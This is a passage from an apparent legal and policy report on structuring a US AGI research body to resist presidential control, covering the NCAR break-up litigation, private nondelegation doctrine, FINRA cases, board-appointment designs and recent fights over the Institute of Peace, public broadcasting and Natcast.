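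The programme's money may have come partly from other research, although in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Even if he is right, the department can change what its laboratories work on by choosing which projects to fund. But the programme is a poor test of whether a contractor could resist, because it offered the laboratories money for work that many of their scientists probably wanted to do.

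### The plan to break up the atmospheric research centre

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, is a better test because its contractor went to court. The National Science Foundation (NSF) set up the centre in 1960, and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, a nonprofit consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has run it since. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Files Requests to Make Proposals Public*, NSF renewed the agreement in 2023 to run through 2028 and raised no objections to the consortium's work.

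*Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) describes a draft memo which indicates that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, had approved a break-up of NCAR by November 2025. Staff proposed in emails "taking action against" climate research and moving major equipment to other operators. One official objected to a laboratory's work on greenhouse gases because it informed emissions rules that the administration opposed. Although a research centre must be objective, officials used their own policies to choose which of its research to keep.

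Vought announced the break-up on social media on 16 December. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* found that nobody had told the centre or the consortium beforehand. The order also traces how the decision to take away the centre's supercomputing facility in Wyoming reached the contractor:

- In November 2025 the budget office identified the facility as a target.
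- On 4 February 2026 NSF's acting chief of staff told its head of research facilities to pursue a transfer to the University of Wyoming.
- On 12 February an NSF grants officer wrote to the centre's director that the agency had decided to transfer the facility. The letter also barred the centre and the consortium from commenting publicly on the restructuring without approval.
- On 11 March the centre's leaders asked an NSF official for the reason. He answered, "Because NSF has said so."

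The consortium legally owned the facility, but this gave it little protection because its agreements allowed NSF to order a transfer of ownership. By March, according to Eos, bidders were coming forward to manage the whole centre.

The consortium sued in March, and on 1 June Judge R. Brooke Jackson temporarily blocked the transfer. He ruled that NSF had probably broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. NSF had given none, and it had announced its decision a month before its own deadline for public comments. It admitted that it had not yet properly considered the roughly 2,500 responses it received.

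Jackson also saw evidence of a political motive. The day before Vought's announcement, President Trump had attacked Colorado's governor for refusing to free Tina Peters, a former county clerk convicted over election tampering. A White House official then linked the plan for the centre to the governor's failure to work with the President.

The consortium got relief much faster than Rebecca Slaughter did. It won a court order less than four months after NSF's letter, while it was still running the supercomputer. But the threat alone did damage. The judge counted 33 employees who had left in the preceding months, many of them citing the centre's uncertain future, and the consortium estimated that replacing each one would take six months to three years.

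The ruling may not help an AGI contractor much, though. Jackson did not hold that the White House lacked the right to break up the centre. He wrote that NSF might have reached the same decision if it had considered the comments, so a more careful agency could try again with better reasons. His order also covers only the centre's supercomputing facility.

An Energy Department contractor might find it harder to get such an order. The atmospheric centre operates under a cooperative agreement, a form of financial assistance, while Los Alamos operates under a procurement contract. Disputes over procurement contracts normally go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly award money and rarely order an agency to keep a contractor.

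The dispute continued into the autumn. In August the Environmental Defense Fund filed its own lawsuit, arguing that the administration has no authority to close the centre (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). The consortium then asked the court to make its order permanent. It cited a 15 December email in which the White House told agencies to prepare immediate actions against Colorado (Booth, 2026, *New evidence shows Boulder climate lab was dismantled*).

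Congress could have protected the centre more directly. Skeptical Science's *The future of NCAR remains highly uncertain* explains that Congress funds NSF and leaves it to pass money on to the centre. Colorado's two senators proposed amendments to the 2026 spending bill to protect the centre, but the amendments failed.

### Could an AI centre have better terms?

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an AI laboratory, and Harris and Harris mention a consortium of research centres, but they do not claim that either would have much independence from the President. A consortium would give the project more expertise, but the President could still put pressure on every sponsor, because each must be an executive agency.

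A sponsoring agreement could give an AGI contractor more bargaining power by letting it own the chips and the trained models. If the President ended the agreement, the government would have to build a new project elsewhere. Some research centres, including those run by the nonprofits RAND and MITRE, already work largely from their contractors' own premises. But an agency that had paid for the data centres would be unlikely to give them away, and if it did, the contractor's owners would control the most powerful AI in the country.

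Congress could instead name the contractor in a statute and forbid the sponsor from replacing it without new legislation. *Slaughter* does not directly address such a law, because the contractor's managers would not be federal officers. The sponsor could still withhold work and money unless Congress restricted that too. With those restrictions, the contractor would be much closer to a chartered nonprofit than to an ordinary research centre.

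## Would a chartered nonprofit with a private board do better?

A chartered nonprofit with a private board would be better protected from presidential control than a government corporation or a federal research centre, if it only built and studied its own models. The President could not fire its directors, and no sponsoring agency could hire someone else to run it. But the nonprofit could not also regulate other labs, because under the private nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give regulatory power to a private body that no public official controls.

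Congress would therefore face a dilemma over who appoints the board. If the government has permanent authority to appoint a majority, the nonprofit is part of the government under the test the Supreme Court applied to Amtrak, and the President can dismiss its directors if they exercise executive power. If private people or institutions appoint the majority, the President probably has no constitutional claim to dismiss them, but the nonprofit can only advise regulators, not regulate other labs itself. That limit matters little if the nonprofit doesn't need power over its competitors, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants the same independent experts to build AGI and decide what private labs may build.

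### Why a private body cannot regulate

The leading case is Carter v. Carter Coal, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1936 against letting coal producers set wages and hours for their industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies that had to follow their rules. Judge Brown later used the ruling against Amtrak.

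Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this law in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

Brown objected that Amtrak was regulating companies it competed with. A nonprofit with no financial interest in its rivals' failure might avoid that objection, but it would still face the broader objection that only the government may regulate. Justices Alito and Thomas developed this argument in separate opinions in the 2015 Supreme Court case about Amtrak.

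Alito warned that the government can regulate without accountability by passing off its own work as "an independent private concern". He also thought private regulators were harder to justify than agencies, because an agency that writes rules under a vague statute can at least claim to be using the executive power, while a private body has no constitutional power of its own. The government did not dispute that Congress cannot delegate regulatory authority to a private entity.

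Thomas derived the doctrine from the clauses that give legislative power to Congress, executive power to the President and judicial power to the courts. A private body is none of these, so it cannot exercise any of the three powers. He also argued that a government corporation the President does not adequately control is no better qualified to exercise executive power than a private company. On this view, whoever licensed training runs would have to answer to the President, whatever kind of body they worked for.

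Justice Jackson doubts that private nondelegation is a separate doctrine. In a 2025 concurrence, which FindLaw reproduces, she wrote that nothing in the Constitution's text appears to forbid every delegation to a private party, and she cited scholarship that finds little historical support for such a rule. But no other justice joined her, so Congress would take a large risk by relying on her view.

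### Advice that an agency can refuse

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how much a private body may do under supervision. The case concerned a fund, paid for by telecommunications companies, that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, collects the money and estimates each quarter how much the programmes will cost. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those estimates to set the share of revenue that the companies must pay.

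Kagan, writing for six justices, held that the FCC controlled the nonprofit. The FCC appoints its directors and approves its budget. The nonprofit may not make policy, and must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to one of the nonprofit's decisions can have the FCC review it afresh. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamps the nonprofit's estimates. Kagan replied that this did not matter, because the estimates cannot take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

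An AGI nonprofit could similarly test private labs' models and recommend which training runs the Commerce Department should license. The department could follow every recommendation for years without breaking the rule, so the nonprofit might be very influential in ordinary times. But it would lose that influence as soon as the President disagreed with its recommendations, because the commerce secretary answers to him.

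The appeals court in this case had held that Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC, combined with the FCC's reliance on a private company, was unconstitutional. It compared the combination to the two layers of removal protection that the Supreme Court struck down in 2010. Kagan rejected the comparison because both layers had weakened the President's power to remove officers, whereas the limits on delegation to agencies and to private bodies address different problems. A nonprofit could therefore advise a department with broad licensing powers without that combination alone making the arrangement unconstitutional.

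Congress could no longer solve the problem by having an independent agency supervise the nonprofit, because in *Slaughter* the Court let the President fire the heads of independent agencies. A year earlier, Kavanaugh had suggested in a concurrence that the Court should either do this or restrict the powers that Congress gives these agencies.

### FINRA and Alpine Securities

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a closer model for a nonprofit meant to regulate. This private body writes rules for brokerage firms and punishes those that break them, under SEC supervision. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, a FINRA panel found in 2022 that the brokerage Alpine Securities had misused customers' funds and charged them unfair prices. FINRA later decided that Alpine had violated its cease-and-desist order more than 35,000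 times, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm.

By then Alpine had already sued FINRA, and in November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably could not expel it this way unless the SEC reviewed the decision first. A brokerage that cannot trade may not survive long enough to win a later review. An AGI nonprofit that ordered a lab to stop a training run would face a similar objection, since the lab could lose its lead in a few months. A federal official would probably have to approve the order before it took effect.

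The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* notes that this left FINRA's structure intact, except that the SEC must review an expulsion before it happens. The remaining claims went back to trial judge Beryl Howell, who dismissed the lawsuit in April 2026. She rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims and held that Alpine would have to bring the eighth, about the right to a jury trial, directly in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). One of Alpine's lawyers said Alpine would appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

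Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes Howell's conclusion that the President has "no constitutionally endowed supervisory authority over FINRA". A similar ruling would help shield an AGI nonprofit. But Howell relied partly on the fact that FINRA grew out of an association that the industry set up in 1939 without government involvement. A nonprofit that Congress chartered to build AGI could not make that argument. It would meet the first two of Scalia's conditions for being part of the government, so its private status would depend mainly on who appointed its board.

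Howell also stressed that the SEC can change any FINRA rule and review its penalties. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, calls that review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on a record FINRA compiled. A department that supervised an AGI nonprofit might depend on the nonprofit even more, since repeating its tests would take a great deal of computing power and expertise. The nonprofit's experts could then have more influence than their formal role suggests, at least until the President took an interest.

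### What the nonprofit would need

Congress can fund a private body without appointing its board. Since the 1980s it has funded the National Endowment for Democracy, a private nonprofit that supports democratic groups abroad and elects its own directors. But the money passes through the State Department, so the executive branch could withhold it. Congress could instead give an AGI nonprofit a large endowment at the start. That would be safer for the nonprofit, but the endowment would have to pay for several generations of data centres, and Congress is unlikely to provide that much at once.

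The nonprofit could buy its own computing power, or Congress could transfer federal data centres to it. Owning those centres would be better than leasing them, because a lease would make a federal department the nonprofit's landlord. If chips were scarce, the nonprofit might want priority for its orders, as the US-China Commission proposed for AI suppliers, and would need the executive branch's help to get it.

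The President would have much more control if the nonprofit did classified work. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court traced his authority over security clearances to his role as commander in chief, and courts rarely question the denial of a clearance. An administration could paralyse a classified project by withdrawing its leading scientists' clearances. The nonprofit could avoid this by taking no classified work and guarding its models with its own security staff, but it would then get less help from the intelligence agencies against foreign spies and could do little for the armed forces.

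Congress could protect the nonprofit from some kinds of competition without involving an agency. It could exempt the nonprofit from antitrust law, so that private labs could pool their staff and models there. It could also grant the nonprofit exclusive property rights, as it did by giving the US Olympic Committee control over commercial use of the word "Olympic". In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the committee was not part of the government, despite its federal charter and this right.

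Prosecutors or regulators who answer to the President would normally enforce a law against large training runs outside the nonprofit. If they did not, a company he favoured could overtake the nonprofit. Congress might let the nonprofit sue violators. Justice Alito noted in 2015 that private suits to enforce federal law raise difficult questions about executive power, but he was much more troubled by private bodies that make new law.

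The nonprofit could not have its own legal authority over private labs, but it could get some of them to accept its rules by contract. For example, it could offer computing time only to labs that followed its safety standards, though the most reckless labs could refuse.

A bolder option would forbid the Commerce Department from licensing a training run without the nonprofit's consent. The President could then block a run but could not approve one alone. Two 1939 Supreme Court decisions offer some support, because they let private parties decide whether a regulation took effect. In one, tobacco growers voted on whether federal inspection would apply to their market. But Justice Thomas argued in the 2015 Supreme Court case that later law had discredited both decisions. Even if he is wrong, a vote by growers on their own market is easier to defend than a private board's veto over an entire industry.

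### Three ways to choose the board

A self-perpetuating board, like those of many private universities, picks its own successors. A President would find it hard to capture such a board because he would not appoint new directors. But if he chose the first directors, they could pass their seats to like-minded people for decades, and a court might still treat the nonprofit as private because his appointment power was temporary. Outsiders would also have no ordinary way to replace a bad board.

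OpenAI's history suggests that a nonprofit's private board can have less power than it appears to have. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Only one of the four directors who dismissed him stayed on the board. The employees and funders of a chartered AGI lab could put similar pressure on its directors.

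Outside institutions, such as universities or states, could name the directors instead. They could replace a director who did badly, and a President would have to win over several of them to control the board. Universities are vulnerable to pressure because many depend on federal research grants. States have their own taxes and voters, but some governors will always be the President's allies.

The Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority is a useful precedent for a state-appointed board. Virginia and the District of Columbia created the authority, which leases and runs two federally owned airports. The President names three of its 17 directors, and Virginia, Maryland and the District name the other 14. In Kerpen v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority (2018), the Fourth Circuit held that it was not a federal entity.

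If several states created an AGI authority with Congress's consent, it could plausibly fall outside the President's removal power but still have to respect people's constitutional rights, as state bodies must. It might also regulate labs in those states under state law, unless Congress overrode it. This would partly resolve the dilemma, but the states would have to cooperate, and the authority could not regulate labs elsewhere.

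A mixed board might have nine directors, with the President, a group of universities and a group of states naming three each. The President's directors could keep him informed, but he would need two more votes to control the board. He might get them if governors from his party had chosen two of the state directors. Giving him more seats would also make a court more likely to find that the nonprofit was governmental. If its directors then counted as officers of the United States, the universities' appointments would be invalid.

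A board appointed by outside institutions seems the best of the three. It is almost as hard for a President to capture as a self-perpetuating board, and a director who fails can still be replaced.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting and the Smithsonian

Congress provided for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in a 1967 act and funded public radio and television through it until withdrawing the money in 2025. Under its charter, the corporation was not a government agency and its directors were not federal officers. But the President appointed all nine of them, with the Senate's consent, for six-year terms. No more than five could belong to the same party, and they had no for-cause protection against removal.

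The charter also barred federal officials from directing or supervising the corporation. Most of its money went to stations under a formula in the statute, and Congress usually approved the funding two years in advance. These rules made it harder for a President to give the corporation orders, but they did little to stop him from trying to replace its directors. An AGI lab with the same charter would very likely be part of the government, because the President would permanently hold the power to appoint its directors. Their best defence against removal would be to argue that research is not executive power.

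The President appoints none of the regents who govern the Smithsonian Institution, which Congress established in 1846 with a bequest from James Smithson. The board has 17 members: the Vice President, the Chief Justice, three senators, three members of the House and nine citizens. Congress appoints the citizens to six-year terms by joint resolution, which the President can veto. The regents choose the secretary who runs the institution. Congress provides most of the Smithsonian's budget, but in 1997 the D.C. Circuit held that it was not an agency under the Privacy Act.

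An AGI lab on the Smithsonian's model could do research under regents the President did not choose, and the members of Congress on its board could find out what it was doing. But it could not license private labs, because licensing is an executive power, which Congress may not exercise. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1991 when it struck down a board of members of Congress that could veto the Washington airports authority's decisions.

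The lab would also be at risk if a court decided that its research was executive work. In Trump v. Slaughter, Chief Justice Roberts also applied his view of the Mint's board to an early debt commission, and thought the President could have removed even the Vice President from it. The same reasoning could apply to the regents of an AGI lab.

### Who would hold a private board to account?

Critics could object that a private board would answer to nobody. Neither voters nor the President could remove its directors, and people harmed by the lab usually could not claim constitutional rights against it. Justice Alito's principle that "Liberty requires accountability" would apply strongly to a private group that controlled the country's most capable AI.

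Supporters could reply that Congress can write accountability into the charter. The charter could require independent audits and an inspector general, and let Congress's own auditors at the Government Accountability Office examine the accounts. It could also require the board to report dangerous test results to congressional committees.

State law could add another check if Congress incorporated the nonprofit in a state or applied a state's law to it. The directors would have to act with care and put the nonprofit's purpose before their own interests, and the state's attorney general could sue if they did not. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to negotiate conditions with OpenAI before it restructured in October 2025, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit could halt the release of a model.

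These checks would work better against dishonesty than against bad judgement. An auditor can find missing money, but courts generally defer to directors who make an honest and reasonably informed decision. An attorney general who argued only that the board had released a model too soon would probably lose.

Congress could strengthen the state's oversight by putting specific safety duties in the charter. For example, the charter could forbid large training runs until outside reviewers had accepted a safety case. The attorney general could then ask a court to stop a run that broke this rule. But one state's attorney general would have considerable power over a national project, and voters in other states would have no say in who held that office.

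Congress could also reserve the right to amend or repeal the charter, as it usually does. A President who wanted to take over the board could then ask Congress to change the law, but he would need majorities in both houses. If Congress wanted to rein in a board that the President liked, he could veto the change.

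## What happened when presidents moved against bodies like these?

Since January 2025, President Trump has tried to take over, reshape or close many bodies that Congress had made partly independent of the White House. He usually succeeded within a few months. Protecting directors from dismissal did little to stop him. Rules about who may appoint a director or dismiss a chief executive worked better, although a chief executive could win in court and still lose most of the organisation's staff.

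| Body | Legal form | Protection in its statute | What the administration did | Rulings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy Center | Arts centre within the Smithsonian, with its own trustees | Six-year terms, no removal clause | Replaced trustees, February 2025 | None on the dismissals | President became chairman within a week |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Wholly owned government corporation | Five-year terms, no general for-cause rule | Fired three directors, March to June 2025 | None on the dismissals | New directors confirmed December 2025 |
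| Amtrak | For-profit corporation under federal control | Board chooses the chief executive | Pressed the chief executive to go | None | He resigned, March 2025 |
| Smithsonian | Trust run by regents | Regents' secretary chooses museum directors | Announced a museum director's dismissal, May 2025 | None | She resigned two weeks later |
| US Institute of Peace | Nonprofit corporation created by Congress | Directors removable only on listed grounds | Fired most directors, March 2025 | For the directors, then suspended on appeal | Administration regained control, June 2025 |
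| Inter-American Foundation | Government corporation | Board chooses the chief executive | Fired the board and chief executive, named an acting director | Chief executive's dismissal unlawful | Government dropped its appeal, September 2025 |
| US African Development Foundation | Government corporation | Board chooses the president | Named an acting chair, who cut staff and grants | Appointment unlawful, but claims over the dismantling failed | Court barred the acting chair, March 2026 |
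| Voice of America | Broadcaster inside a federal agency | Separate board must approve the director's dismissal | Emptied that board, then tried to fire the director | Dismissal unlawful | Director still protected, November 2026 |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | Nonprofit corporation created by Congress | Six-year terms, ban on federal control | Tried to fire three directors, then asked Congress to cut funding | Injunction refused | Board dissolved it, January 2026 |
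| Natcast | Private nonprofit with federal funding | None, but a contract limited termination | Declared the contract void, August 2025 | None | Effectively dissolved |

### Leaders with little legal protection

The quickest takeover was at the John F. Kennedy Center for the Performing Arts. The President appoints most of its trustees, and the statute does not say whether he can cut their terms short. On 7 February 2025 Trump announced that he would replace several of them. Five days later the new board elected him chairman and dismissed the centre's president. In May it changed its bylaws so that only trustees appointed by the President could vote, and not the members of Congress who sit on the board by law. If Congress gave some of its own members seats on an AGI corporation's board, it would need to put their voting rights in the statute.

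Trump fired two of the Tennessee Valley Authority's six sitting directors in the spring of 2025 and a third in June. A 1940 ruling had upheld Franklin Roosevelt's dismissal of the authority's chairman, so the fired directors had little legal basis for challenging their removal. But Trump did not gain control of the board immediately, because the firings left the nine-seat board without the five directors it needs for a quorum. It could no longer make formal decisions, and the managers carried on under the powers they already had. The Senate confirmed four new directors in December, almost nine months after the first firing. In February 2026 the board voted to keep open two coal plants that the authority had planned to close.

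A quorum rule could help or hurt a President who wanted the model corporation to start a training run. If the run needed a board vote, firing directors might leave too few to approve it. But if the chief executive could start the run unless the board objected, firing directors would remove the main obstacle.

The other two leaders resigned. Amtrak's board chooses its chief executive, but Stephen Gardner left that job in March 2025, saying he wanted the railroad to keep the administration's confidence. The White House had reportedly asked him to go. In May, Trump announced on social media that he had fired Kim Sajet, the director of the Smithsonian's National Portrait Gallery, although the President has no role in hiring for that post. The regents replied that personnel decisions belonged to the Smithsonian's secretary, and Sajet kept going to work. She resigned on 13 June, so no court considered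 whether Trump could dismiss her.

### The Institute of Peace

Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 to study conflicts and train people to resolve them. The model corporation's directors would need to argue that research is not executive power, and the institute's case is the best available test of that argument.

The Institute has a 15-member board. According to Lawfare, twelve members are Senate-confirmed and protected by statute from removal. The other three are the secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University, or their designees. The President could remove one of the twelve for a felony conviction, malfeasance, persistent neglect or inability to do the job. To remove one for any other reason, he needed a recommendation from eight board members or from the relevant congressional committees.

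In March 2025 Trump dismissed most of the appointed directors without using any of these routes. The three government officials stayed on and acted as the board. They replaced the Institute's president first with an official from the foreign-aid agency and later with a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. DOGE staff entered the headquarters on 17 March with help from the Washington police. By the end of the month the new leaders had dismissed nearly all the staff.

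On 19 May Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the fired directors. She called the Institute "neither a traditional Executive branch agency nor an entirely private nonprofit corporation", in a passage of her opinion reproduced in The Jackpot's *United States Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson*. She concluded that it was part of the government but did not exercise executive power, so Congress could protect its directors from removal. The fired leaders returned to the building that week.

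The Institute's reinstated leaders kept control for little more than a month. On 27 June, in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges, all nominated by Trump, suspended Howell's ruling because they thought the government was likely to win its appeal. Their main reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings*, was that the Institute influences foreign affairs through "soft power", including grants and fellowships for people abroad, and a President who cannot control that work is less able to pursue his own foreign policy.

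Two days later the United States Institute of Peace's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc and Application for Emergency Administrative Stay* (2025) asked the full court to step in. The suspension was still in force in November, when another panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to lift part of it. According to Alpert, Vayda and Canady's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), the appeal itself was on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*.

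The June order was only a prediction about the appeal, but it is a bad sign for an AGI corporation. Three judges thought the Institute probably exercised executive power even though it could not give orders to anyone. An AGI lab that shared models with allied governments or invited foreign researchers would affect foreign policy far more than a think tank does. A lab that worked only within the United States might avoid this argument, though other countries would still react to what it built.

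The three officials on the board also made the takeover easier, because they could appoint a new president of the Institute as soon as the other directors were gone. The model corporation's board has no seats for officials, so if a President fired all five of his directors, only the investors' two directors would remain.

### The two development foundations

Three weeks before it suspended Howell's ruling, the appeals court ruled against the President in a dispute over the Inter-American Foundation. Judge Gregory Katsas sided with the foundation's chief executive in that dispute but with the government in the Institute's case. The main difference was that the foundation's case did not depend on protecting anyone from dismissal without cause.

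The Inter-American Foundation and the US African Development Foundation are small government corporations that make development grants. The President appoints their directors with the Senate's consent, and each board chooses the person who runs the foundation. In February 2025 Trump ordered that both "be eliminated to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law".

Two days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aviel v. Gor*, officials told Sara Aviel, the Inter-American Foundation's chief executive, that they planned to lay off most of her staff. They said the President would replace the board if it did not agree. Aviel insisted on the board's approval and said Congress had to be notified of large layoffs. Trump removed the directors, which the statute allowed, then dismissed her by email on 26 February.

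He next named Pete Marocco, an official who was already cutting foreign aid, as acting chair. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Marocco held an emergency board meeting as the only member and voted himself president and chief executive. Two weeks after the appointment, the Justice Department's *Temporary Presidential Designation of Acting Board Members of the Inter-American Foundation* (2025) defended it, arguing that the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed lets him name acting directors to run the two foundations.

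Aviel sued, and on 4 April Judge Loren AliKhan ordered the government to treat her as chief executive again. The government asked the appeals court to suspend that order. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sara Aviel v. Sergio Gor* (2025), Katsas explained in two steps why it should not:

- The statute lets the board appoint the chief executive and does not mention removal, so under the usual rule only the board could dismiss Aviel.
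- Marocco could not dismiss her as the board, because he was not validly on it. The directors answer to nobody but the President, so they are principal officers, and the Senate had not confirmed him. The statute that allows acting officials in many vacant posts does not cover boards like this one.

Judge Neomi Rao dissented. She agreed that Marocco's appointment was probably invalid, but thought the President could dismiss Aviel directly, since nothing in the statute said that only the board could do so. Once he had removed the directors, Aviel was carrying out the law with no supervisor. Rao also argued that courts have no power to reinstate executive officers.

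Rao was right that nobody was supervising Aviel, but Trump had caused that by removing all the directors. He could have fixed it by nominating new ones, who could have fired her. AliKhan issued a final ruling for Aviel in August, and the government dropped its appeal on 2 September. Aviel had been out of her job for 37 days before the first court order.

The African Development Foundation suffered much more damage. Marocco became its acting chair on 28 February and then made himself its president. He ended nearly all its grants, contracts and jobs. One grantee, a Zambian consulting firm that relied on the foundation for all its funding, sued with two employees. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco* (2026), Judge Richard Leon describes what followed:

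- On 1 July 2025 he ordered Marocco to stop acting as chair. The foundation took months to carry out the order.
- In November he narrowed the order to the firm's own grant, because the Supreme Court had just limited how far such orders can reach beyond the people who sue.
- Marocco then called himself president again. He shut the staff out of their offices, the computer systems and the Treasury's payment system.
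- On 13 March 2026 Leon barred him from acting as a director or president and declared that his actions in those roles had no legal force.

Leon rejected the separate claims that the administration had illegally dismantled the foundation. The plaintiffs had not identified a specific decision to close it, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires. The foundation's statute also set only general aims, such as strengthening "the bonds of friendship and understanding" with Africa, and Leon did not think that mass dismissals clearly violated it. He could void an unlawful appointee's actions, but a lawfully appointed board could probably have cut almost as much.

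The two cases suggest that Senate confirmation protects a board better than a for-cause clause does. If a President fired the model corporation's directors, he probably could not immediately replace them with his own people. The African Development Foundation case also supports putting specific safety duties in an AGI body's charter, because Judge Leon would not enforce general aims.

### Pending cases after *Slaughter*

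The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* ended the strongest argument that many fired officials had. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the justices refused the next day to hear an appeal by a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which handles federal employees' complaints. The Institute of Peace's directors can no longer rely on *Humphrey's Executor* either. They now have to show that the Institute exercises no executive power, which the appeals judges had already doubted.

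But cases about who has the power to dismiss an official have survived. On 10 November 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stops the administration from firing Michael Abramowitz, the director of Voice of America, without the approval of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board. Voice of America is a government broadcaster for foreign audiences, and to protect its journalism, Congress gave this bipartisan, Senate-confirmed board the final say over hiring and firing its director. The leaders of its parent agency, the US Agency for Global Media, had tried to dismiss Abramowitz without asking the board.

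*Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (Reason, 2026), by the law professor Jonathan Adler, explains Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion for a unanimous panel. Pillard reasoned that Abramowitz is an inferior officer and that the President controls him "transitively", because the President has adequate control over the advisory board and the board can control Abramowitz. In her view, this keeps the chain of command that Article II requires.

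Adler doubts that this control is real. Trump removed members of the advisory board in 2025, and six of its seven seats are empty, so it cannot meet. Unless the Senate confirms new members, Abramowitz stays even if the President wants him gone. Adler expects the administration to take the case to the Supreme Court, which could use it to reconsider *Morrison v. Olson*.

This ruling helps the model corporation's chief safety officer more than any other decision since *Slaughter*. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress can leave an inferior officer's dismissal to the department head, which was previously unsettled. The President could dismiss the corporation's directors, but only a working board could dismiss the officer. If he removed so many directors at once that the board could not act, he would have to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements before the officer could be dismissed.

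The officer's position would still be weaker than Abramowitz's in one respect, because the Supreme Court is more likely to insist on direct presidential control of someone who can stop the country's largest training run than of someone who runs a news service. Keeping the director also did not keep the organisation intact. *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute* (Hoyt, 2026) describes the attempted firing as part of a "massive teardown" of the parent agency.

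Other disputes are still open. According to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*, the administration has asked the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Shira Perlmutter from the Copyright Office while her case continues. It argues that Lisa Cook's success at the Federal Reserve does not entitle Perlmutter to the same treatment. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that in mid-November the same court was considering the removal of members of two "obscure government boards".

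### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

In April 2025 the White House emailed three of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's five sitting directors that the President had dismissed them. The corporation sued. Its directors had no protection against removal without cause, but its charter made it subject to the District of Columbia's law on nonprofits. The board used that law to change its bylaws so that nobody, "including the President of the United States", could remove a director unless two-thirds of the other directors agreed.

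In June Judge Randolph Moss refused an injunction. He found that the corporation and its directors had not shown that they were likely to win, or that they would suffer irreparable harm without one. But he did not order the three directors to leave, and they kept voting. In July the Justice Department sued to remove them.

The dispute lost most of its importance later that month, when Congress, at Trump's request, cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation's next two years. The House passed the measure by 216 votes to 213 and the Senate by 51 to 48. Most of the corporation's staff left by the end of September, and in January 2026 the board voted to dissolve it.

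The bylaws gave the directors a few months, and might have given them longer if the corporation had had its own income. Funding two years in advance did not protect it, because a simple majority in each house could cancel the money with the President's agreement. An AGI corporation that depended on appropriations, even multiyear ones, would have the same weakness.

A President who wanted AGI would be less willing to close the lab than Trump was to close a broadcaster. He might threaten its budget to get a decision he wanted, or ask Congress to move its funding to a more cooperative lab. The directors could not easily respond by dissolving the corporation, because somebody would still get the chips and the trained models.

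### Natcast

Natcast is the closest of these cases to an AGI project, because its job was to run a national research centre for an advanced technology. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises the American semiconductor industry, required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center. The centre would do research, build prototypes, train workers and invest in new companies. Congress said it should operate as a public-private consortium, but did not specify what legal body should run it.

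The Commerce Department decided on an independent nonprofit. The Justice Department's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) describes how officials set it up. In 2023 they chose a five-member committee, which picked the nonprofit's trustees. The Commerce Department gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws, a draft certificate of incorporation and legal advice it had paid for. The trustees incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware that October, using documents much like the drafts. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the commerce secretary and had helped choose the committee.

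On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, the Commerce Department signed an agreement to pay Natcast up to $7.4 billion. The money was supposed to last until 2034, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser*. The agreement was meant to be hard to undo. It required advance payments every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and the government could terminate it only for certain reasons and through certain procedures, not simply for convenience. The department's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) criticises these terms as "purporting to tie future administrations' hands".

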